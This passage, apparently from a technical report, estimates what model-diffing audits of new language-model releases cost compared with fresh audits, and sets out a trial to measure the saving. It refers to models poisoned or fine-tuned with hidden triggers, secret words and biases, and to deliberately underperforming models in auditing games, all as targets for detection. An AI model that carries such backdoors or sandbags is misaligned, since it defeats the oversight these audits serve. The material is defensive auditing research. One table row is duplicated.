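| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Five others, each | 1 | 1 |

The other five include Qwen features for COVID-19's origins and the South China Sea, and a Llama feature for Native American history. The three runs with the same settings found nine, three and four of these ten features, an average of 53 per cent. The researchers went on to analyse the run with nine in detail, so closer reading may account for part of its lead. The true average is probably lower than 53 per cent, because a feature that every run missed isn't on the list.

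If each run finds a feature with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To reach a target T, auditors need

k = log(1 − T) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Chance of success in one run | Runs for 90% | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 in 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 in 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
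| 1 in 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

These numbers are rough because the probabilities are estimated from so few runs. A feature found in two runs out of three could have a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent, and even one found in five out of five could have a rate as low as 55 per cent. The independence assumption can also fail badly. All the runs use the same layer and the same text, so if a concept is active only in another layer, or in situations the text lacks, no number of repeats will reveal it. Changing the layer or the text for some of the runs is therefore a better use of money than changing only the seed.

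An extra run costs $72 in GPU time at the prices used earlier, and labelling 6,554 new-only features costs about $500. If the label filter flags as many features as it did for Qwen, steering them costs $129 and expert reading about $3,100, which brings the total to roughly $3,800 per run. The diff saved $9,256 in the invented budget, so a third extra run would use up the saving. Auditors can skip features they reviewed in an earlier run. If half the flagged features are repeats, an extra run costs about $2,200, and the fifth would use up the saving. Six runs, the number needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding the narrowest features, would still cost more than the diff saved.

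That calculation unfairly compares six crosscoders with one fresh dictionary, since fresh dictionaries also vary with the seed. Training and labelling another fresh dictionary costs over $10,000 in the same budget, so if both audits need the same number of repeats, the diff keeps its cost advantage and may increase it. The number of repeats each audit needs for equal detection is unknown.

### What comparing outputs can find

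A crosscoder also has to be compared with methods that use only the models' answers. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts, send them to two models and look for systematic differences. Each agent had up to ten turns and could request up to five parallel samples from both models. The team told each agent to assume that the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise. They ran 50 agents with different starting prompts for each pair of models.

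The agents found real differences between released models. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused requests for weapons or violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. When the agents compared two identical models, they seldom reported a difference.

The team also planted changes through hidden instructions, such as one to reply in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agents were better at identifying the changed behaviour than at working out what triggered it. That helps an audit, but auditors would still need to find the trigger, because it determines how often the problem will appear in use.

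On subtler changes, such as answers about 10 per cent longer or a different indentation in Python code, the agents almost always did better than a nearly identical agent that saw only one model. This is good evidence that comparing versions helps an auditor notice such changes. It supports model diffing in general, but doesn't show whether the auditor needs a dictionary.

The approach failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The agents missed this assumption. They reported that the altered model gave shorter answers with less formatting, and several of these differences seemed real on inspection. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the altered model's other changes, which were more noticeable than the intended one. The same problem could arise in a real audit, because a new release also brings many harmless changes that could distract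 from a harmful one.

Kempf and colleagues missed the same behaviour with both of their methods. They compared answers to 1,000 real user prompts and later found that the assumption never appeared in those answers, since few of the prompts could have brought it out. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Their study doesn't test this, because their SAE belonged to a separate model that read the finished answers.

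Running 50 such agents for ten turns each would cost about $200 at the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, compared with $10,000 for labelling a full dictionary. This assumes that each turn uses one prompt and that answers average 500 tokens, in which case the agents would read about 11 million tokens, and the models and agents together would write about 3 million. People would still have to check the reports.

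### Using the scores behind each word

Auditors who can see the scores a model gives to possible next tokens can detect changes that rarely show in its text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) tests the amplification method that Anthropic applied to Sonnet 4.5, using a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad. On one unrelated prompt, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples or 89 amplified ones, each of which requires running both the original and fine-tuned models.

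*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores without generating any text. The method runs both models on ordinary web pages and records, at each position, which tokens the new model favours most compared with the old one. It then counts which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking favours words such as "cake" even on pages about something else. On a model with planted biases, one pass produced words related to more than a third of the biases, without anyone having to guess a bias in advance. The two models must share a tokenizer.

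A model's outputs can even be more informative than its internals. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test on 108 models poisoned to misbehave on one task. Comparing next-token probabilities placed the poisoned task among the top three suspected tasks for 73 models. Comparing hidden states did so for 25, and comparing the outputs of the attention layers did so for 29. The internal signals were simple, such as averages over the final layer, so a dictionary might still do better.

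### The case for looking inside

The best evidence for internal methods comes from the Activation Difference Lens. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random texts. They average the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens, then translate the average into related words and steer the model with it. An agent reads the results and tries to work out what the fine-tuning was for.

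On 33 altered models, the agent identified the broad purpose of the alteration in 91 per cent of cases when it had internal information and could send five prompts to the two models. An agent with 50 prompts but no internal information succeeded in 39 per cent. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 30 per cent and 1 per cent. Extra prompting did not make up for the missing information at any amount tested.

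However, the signal weakens quickly when the training is broader. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general topic. Kocher and colleagues' method, which uses only output scores, held up better on this mixture. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A real release combines many kinds of training, so an auditor cannot expect the 91 per cent detection rate.

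Internal methods can still reveal something the model never writes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns the difference in activations directly into sentences. In tests on models trained to keep a word secret, these sentences included the word for most of the models, often without any output from them. The tool was trained on the original model and usually kept working on lightly fine-tuned versions, though its quality clearly dropped for the largest model. If that holds for frontier models, auditors could reuse the tool as they now reuse an SAE.

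Neither of these methods requires a crosscoder, so their success is not a reason to train one. In a test with a separate grader, *Delta-Crosscoder* did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and bad advice, and less well on the model with a preference for cats. Unlike an averaged difference, a crosscoder gives auditors individual features that they can steer and look for again in later versions. That may make it worth training to explain a problem, but less so to notice one.

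It is hard to rank the methods more finely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers have never compared weight-based methods with activation-based ones. The scores also have no common scale, since one weight-based study counts the inputs on which a method detects a hidden trigger, while the Activation Difference Lens is graded on its description of a whole model.

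The saving depends on how much the findings overlap. Suppose diffing agents find six of ten planted flaws and a crosscoder finds seven, including five that the agents also found. If the crosscoder costs $15,000 including expert time, the two flaws it adds cost $7,500 each, compared with about $2,100 per flaw if all seven are counted.

### A trial that would measure the saving

None of the studies described above randomly assigned audit teams to a diff or a fresh audit and compared their effort and findings. The closest are a Google DeepMind study, which compared agents that saw two models with agents that saw one, and the Activation Difference Lens study, which compared agents with and without internal information. Neither used a fresh dictionary as the baseline or counted expert hours. Human teams have searched for planted problems in auditing games, with mixed success. In one game that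 Kocher and colleagues cite, a team had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and classified only one correctly. These games show that the task is hard, but they didn't compare the two kinds of audit.

A suitable trial could work as follows.

1. One group builds an old version and several new ones. Some flaws are already in the old version, some involve an old feature in a new context, and some are new. A few new versions have only harmless changes. The builders mix the planted training data with ordinary post-training data, so that the flaws don't leave unrealistically clear traces.
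2. A separate team audits the old version in full and records the cost. Everyone in the trial receives its written report, but only the diff teams receive the dictionary, the labels and the stored activations.
3. The organisers assign teams at random to a diff-based or a fresh audit, after grouping them by experience. The teams don't know how many flaws there are.
4. Every team has the same limit, such as 40 expert hours, and logs its hours, GPU time and model queries for each step in the cost formula. It also records when it made each finding, so the organisers can compare detection after 10 or 20 hours as well as at the end.
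5. Judges who don't know which method a team used decide whether each report describes a planted flaw, a real but unplanned difference or a false alarm.
6. The organisers repeat the exercise over at least three successive versions, because a single comparison cannot reveal accumulated errors.

Adding a third group with only diffing agents and output scores would show how much either kind of dictionary contributes.

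The main difficulty is size. Suppose the fresh audit finds 70 per cent of the flaws, and the organisers want to rule out that the diff is worse by 20 points or more. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the diff and an 80 per cent chance of accepting one that is equally good), they need

n = 6.18 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.2² ≈ 65

chances to find a flaw in each group. If every team examines a model with five flaws, that is 13 teams per group. Results within a team will be correlated, because a skilled team finds more of everything. A correlation of 0.2 raises the requirement to 24 teams. With one expert per team, 48 experts working 40 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $288,000. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would multiply the number of teams by four.

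Even a 20-point margin is too wide to ensure that the diff-based audit saves money per flaw found. In the invented budget, the fresh audit costs $50,144 and the diff-based one $40,888. If the fresh audit finds 70 per cent of the flaws, the diff-based audit must find at least 57 per cent, or 13 points fewer, to match its cost per flaw found. At 60 per cent, the saving per flaw is about 5 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if both audits find 70 per cent. This measure still favours the diff-based audit because it counts only the money spent on the audit, and a dangerous missed flaw could cost far more than that.

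Agents could make a larger trial affordable. The Activation Difference Lens study ran each setting five times on 33 models, or 165 audits per setting. Repeated runs on one model are not independent, so the number of models and flaws matters more than the number of runs. A developer could first compare the methods using agents, then check whether the ranking holds for a smaller group of human teams. Developers are well placed to do this because they already have the checkpoints, the earlier audits and the staff who would otherwise carry out a fresh audit.

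## A worked estimate for three kinds of release

For a hypothetical model with 80 billion parameters, a diff-based audit costs 38 per cent less than a fresh one if only the post-training is new. It costs 10 per cent less after continued pretraining, and 6 per cent more for a new base with a new architecture. These figures combine published prices with a lot of guesswork, and two inputs are uncertain enough that the first saving could be a loss.

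### What each item costs

The imagined model's activations have 8,192 entries, and the auditors train one dictionary of 131,072 features on one layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 36 GPU-hours per model to collect activations, mostly from models a tenth of this size, so the estimate here is 360. Doubling the width of the activations doubles the training time, to 48 GPU-hours for a crosscoder and 24 for a fresh dictionary.

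The price of a GPU-hour depends on how the auditors buy it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for an index of actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for 36 advertised offers. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for each H100 that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026.

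For labels, the central figure uses the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic lists at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The low figure uses Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5, and the high figure uses Claude Opus 4.1. The low and high figures both assume 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per query.

All amounts in this table are in dollars.

| Cost | Low | Central | High | Basis |
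|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 for an hour | 2.74 | 3.53 | 5.97 | Reported |
| Collecting one model's activations | 986 | 1,271 | 2,149 | Reported price, assumed scaling |
| Training a fresh dictionary | 66 | 85 | 143 | Reported price, assumed scaling |
| Training a crosscoder | 132 | 169 | 287 | Reported price, assumed scaling |
| Fine-tuning the old dictionary | 7 | 8 | 14 | Reported price, assumed scaling |
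| Labelling every feature | 1,250 | 6,500 | 18,750 | Reported price, assumed query length |
| Checking 1,600 old labels | 29 | 150 | 437 | Reported price, assumed query length |
| One expert hour | 75 | 150 | 300 | Assumed |
| Validating one suspect | 20 | 38 | 100 | Assumed |
| Work the diff does not touch | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Assumed |

The central value in the last row pays for 200 expert hours.

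### How much there is to review

When the two versions share a base, the auditors fine-tune the old dictionary so that its features keep their labels, and train a crosscoder to find what changed. For a new architecture, they instead train a dedicated feature crosscoder and look for old features that match the new ones.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed share, new post-training | 0.2% | 5% | 33% | Low and high reported, central assumed |
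| Changed share, continued pretraining | 5% | 15% | 40% | Assumed |
| Features without a usable old label, new architecture | 25% | 70% | 100% | Low and central reported for other models, high assumed |
| Changed features that the label filter flags | 2.8% | 4.1% | 5.4% | Reported |
| Suspects that a fresh audit validates | 100 | 1,000 | 5,324 | Assumed |
| Extra false alarms in the diff | 0 | 0 | 500 | Assumed |
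| Old findings to test again | 50 | 100 | 300 | Assumed |
| Extra set-up hours, shared base | 0 | 10 | 40 | Assumed |
| Extra set-up hours, new architecture | 10 | 40 | 100 | Assumed |
| Crosscoder runs | 1 | 1 | 3 | Assumed |
| GPU-hours to run the old version again | 0 | 0 | 360 | Assumed |

The figures of 25 and 70 per cent come from the studies that trained two dictionaries on the same model with different seeds. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match better than that, so 70 per cent may be optimistic.

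The high figure for a fresh audit, 5,324 suspects, is the total number of features the filter would flag. The central estimate assumes the team reads the 1,000 that look most serious.

The set-up hours cover preliminary experiments and tuning and, for a new architecture, aligning tokens and preparing the transfer test.

### The three calculations

A fresh audit costs $75,856. With new post-training only, the calculation for the diff runs as follows.

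1. The auditors kept the old activations, so they collect only the new version's, for $1,271.
2. The crosscoder, the fine-tuned dictionary and ten hours of set-up cost $169 + $8 + $1,500, or $1,678 before rounding.
3. New labels for 5 per cent of the features cost $325, and checks on old labels cost $150.
4. The filter flags 266 of the changed features. With 100 old findings to test again, the auditors validate 366 suspects at $38 each, for $13,908.
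5. The remaining work still costs $30,000.

The total is $47,332, so S = 1 − 47,332 / 75,856, or 37.6 per cent. The table gives the subtotals in dollars for all three cases.

| Work | Fresh audit | New post-training | Continued pretraining | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1,271 | 1,271 | 1,271 | 1,271 |
| Dictionary and set-up | 85 | 1,678 | 1,678 | 6,169 |
| Labels | 6,500 | 475 | 1,125 | 4,700 |
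| Validation | 38,000 | 13,908 | 34,162 | 38,608 |
| Untouched work | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 75,856 | 47,332 | 68,236 | 80,748 |
| S | – | 37.6% | 10.0% | −6.4% |

After continued pretraining, the diff still avoids most of the labelling. But three times as many features have changed, so the auditors have 899 suspects to validate, nearly as many as in the fresh audit.

With a new architecture, the crosscoder's exclusive section yields about 266 suspects. Another 65 per cent of the features are shared but have no usable old label, so the auditors screen them as they would in a fresh audit and find 650 more. The 100 old findings bring the total to 1,016. Reusing 30 per cent of the labels saves less than the set-up costs, and the auditors would need to reuse about 41 per cent to break even. A team might still want the comparison to learn about the two models.

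The first two results somewhat understate the savings from diffing, because the diff team reads every flagged feature that changed, while the fresh audit reads only about a fifth of its flagged features. If the diff team were equally selective, it would validate 150 suspects after new post-training, and S would rise to 48 per cent. But it would then examine the changes less closely, and new problems are most likely to be found there.

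### The ceiling on the saving

A diff can reduce only labelling and validation. If these make up a share x of the fresh audit and the diff removes a share y of them, then

S = x · y − E / C_fresh

where E is what the comparison adds for computing and set-up. With x at 60 per cent and y at 90 per cent, the saving cannot exceed 54 per cent, and that is before the crosscoder's extra cost. If E is 2 per cent of the fresh budget, the limit is 52 per cent. A perfect diff that removed all the labelling and validation at no cost would save 60 per cent.

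The imagined audit is close to this example. Labelling and validation make up 58.7 per cent of the fresh budget, and after new post-training the diff removes 67.7 per cent of that spending. This saves 39.7 per cent of the fresh budget, but the extra $1,593 reduces the saving by 2.1 points, to about 37.6 per cent.

This gives a quick test of any claimed saving. A saving of 80 per cent, for example, is possible only if labelling and validation make up at least 80 per cent of the fresh audit. That could be true of a budget that covers only the dictionary work, but it is unlikely for a whole pre-release audit.

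### Changing one input at a time

The next table varies each input for the new post-training case and leaves the others at their central values. The widest ranges come first.

| Input | Range | S at low value | S at high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects in the fresh audit | 100 to 5,324 | −14% | 80% |
| Changed share (q) | 0.2% to 33% | 51% | −39% |
| Untouched work | $10,000 to $100,000 | 51% | 20% |
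| Extra false alarms | 0 to 500 | 38% | 13% |
| Cost of validating one suspect | $20 to $100 | 30% | 49% |
| Crosscoder runs | 1 to 3 | 38% | 23% |
| Old findings to test again | 50 to 300 | 40% | 28% |
| Old findings to test again | 50 to 300 | 40% | 28% |
| Share that the filter flags | 2.8% to 5.4% | 42% | 33% |
| Extra set-up | 0 to 40 hours | 40% | 32% |
| Expert pay per hour | $75 to $300 | 42% | 35% |
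| Running the old version again | No or yes | 38% | 36% |
| GPU price per hour | $2.74 to $5.97 | 38% | 37% |

The number of suspects the team would have validated without a diff and the value of q affect the estimate far more than the other inputs. The team's managers can look up or decide the first, but somebody has to measure q. It affects the estimate mostly through expert time. Raising q from 5 to 33 per cent adds $1,820 to the cost of labelling and more than $56,000 to the cost of validation.

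The saving disappears when q reaches about 19 per cent. The auditors know q before they start reading, so if it is too high, they can abandon the diff and use the activations they have already collected for a fresh audit. They would lose $1,678, or about 2 per cent of the fresh audit's budget. They could also cap validation at 1,000 suspects. At a q of 33 per cent, this saves 3 per cent but leaves many flagged changes unread.

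On average, dismissing a false alarm takes as much work as confirming a real problem, so about 750 extra false alarms would cancel the whole saving. That many is plausible for closely related versions, since mirror features can fill thousands of slots in a crosscoder.

Each extra crosscoder run costs $5,548 if half of the suspects it raises are repeats. Only $169 of this is for training. Two extra runs reduce the saving to 23 per cent, but only if the fresh audit still uses one dictionary. If it also needs three, and half the suspects in each extra dictionary are repeats, S rises to 54 per cent, because each extra fresh dictionary has to be labelled in full and yields far more suspects.

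Higher expert pay increases the dollars the diff saves but slightly lowers the percentage saved, because expert time makes up most of both budgets and the saving on labels becomes a smaller share of the total.

GPU prices have little effect on this estimate, but for a model with 800 billion active parameters per token, rerunning the old version would cost $12,708, almost half of the $28,524 that the diff saves.

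### Averaging over several releases

To budget for a year, a developer needs the average saving across all its releases. Suppose it releases four updates with new post-training and then a new base, which gets a full audit, as the previous base did. If the auditors compare each update with the version just before it, they save $28,524 on each update and nothing on the new base. The average saving is $22,819 per release, or 30 per cent. Using a crosscoder for the new base would lower the average to 29 per cent.

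Because missed flaws accumulate under this plan, the auditors may prefer to compare each update with the last version that had a full audit. If 5 per cent of features change with every update, the changed share after k updates is

qₖ = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Updates since the full audit | Changed share | Saving on that release | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $28,524 | 38% |
| 2 | 9.8% | $18,601 | 25% |
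| 3 | 14.3% | $9,188 | 12% |
| 4 | 18.5% | $245 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 22.6% | −$8,265 | −11% |

The diff therefore breaks even at the fourth update. From the fifth onwards, a full audit is cheaper as well as more thorough.

A full audit can be worthwhile before then because, although it saves no work itself, it reduces the work needed for the diffs that follow. If a base stays in use for a long time and every nth release gets a full audit, the average saving per release is (s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁) / n, where sₖ is the saving k updates after the last full audit.

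| Full audit at every | Average saving per release | S |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd release | $14,262 | 19% |
| 3rd release | $15,708 | 21% |
| 4th release | $14,078 | 19% |
| 5th release | $11,312 | 15% |
| 6th release | $8,049 | 11% |

The best interval between full audits is three releases, though two or four would cost only slightly more. Another diff is worth running only if it would save more than the average so far. A third diff in a row saves $9,188, well below the average of $15,708, so a full audit is better at that point.

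For the developer with four updates and then a new base, an additional full audit at the second or third update raises the average saving from 15 to 20 per cent. The extra audit costs $75,856 but lowers the total bill, because it replaces one diff and makes at least one later diff much cheaper. This plan is preferable when updates are frequent.

The best interval between full audits depends on q. If only 1 per cent of features changed with each update, the auditors could wait much longer before the amount of work became a reason to do a full audit. The accumulation of missed flaws would then limit the interval.

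### What cheaper labels do to the saving

The cost of labelling is falling much faster than the cost of expert time. The next table shows the new post-training case recalculated with three labelling models. The net saving is the saving minus the comparison's extra cost of $1,593.

| Labelling model | Saved on labels | Saved on validation | Net saving | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $17,375 | $24,092 | $39,874 | 45% |
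| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6,025 | $24,092 | $28,524 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1,158 | $24,092 | $23,657 | 34% |

With Opus 4.1, labels account for 42 per cent of the saving before subtracting the extra costs. With Haiku 4.5, they account for about 5 per cent, and the diff is worth doing mainly because it spares experts from reading suspects.

Discounts further reduce the money saved by reusing old labels. Anthropic offers a discount for jobs that can wait, and on Opus 5.5 it charges only 5 per cent of the normal input price for text it has recently processed and stored. Labelling queries repeat the same instructions and examples. If these made up half of the input, the two discounts together would reduce the cost of labelling the whole dictionary from $6,500 to about $2,000.

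GPU prices have moved differently. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The broader price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* had fallen from $6.62 in late 2023 and stayed close to $2.80 over those months. But the same page lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. For a model of this size, auditors should worry more about having no GPUs when a release is due than about the price, and should book them in advance.

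The number of expert hours saved doesn't depend on any of these prices. At about 15 minutes per suspect, the fresh audit takes 443 expert hours, including the 200 for untouched work, and the diff takes 299, a saving of 144 hours, or 33 per cent. If agents cut the cost of validating a suspect to $20 and Haiku 4.5 writes the labels, the dollar saving falls to $12,245, or 23 per cent of a smaller budget.
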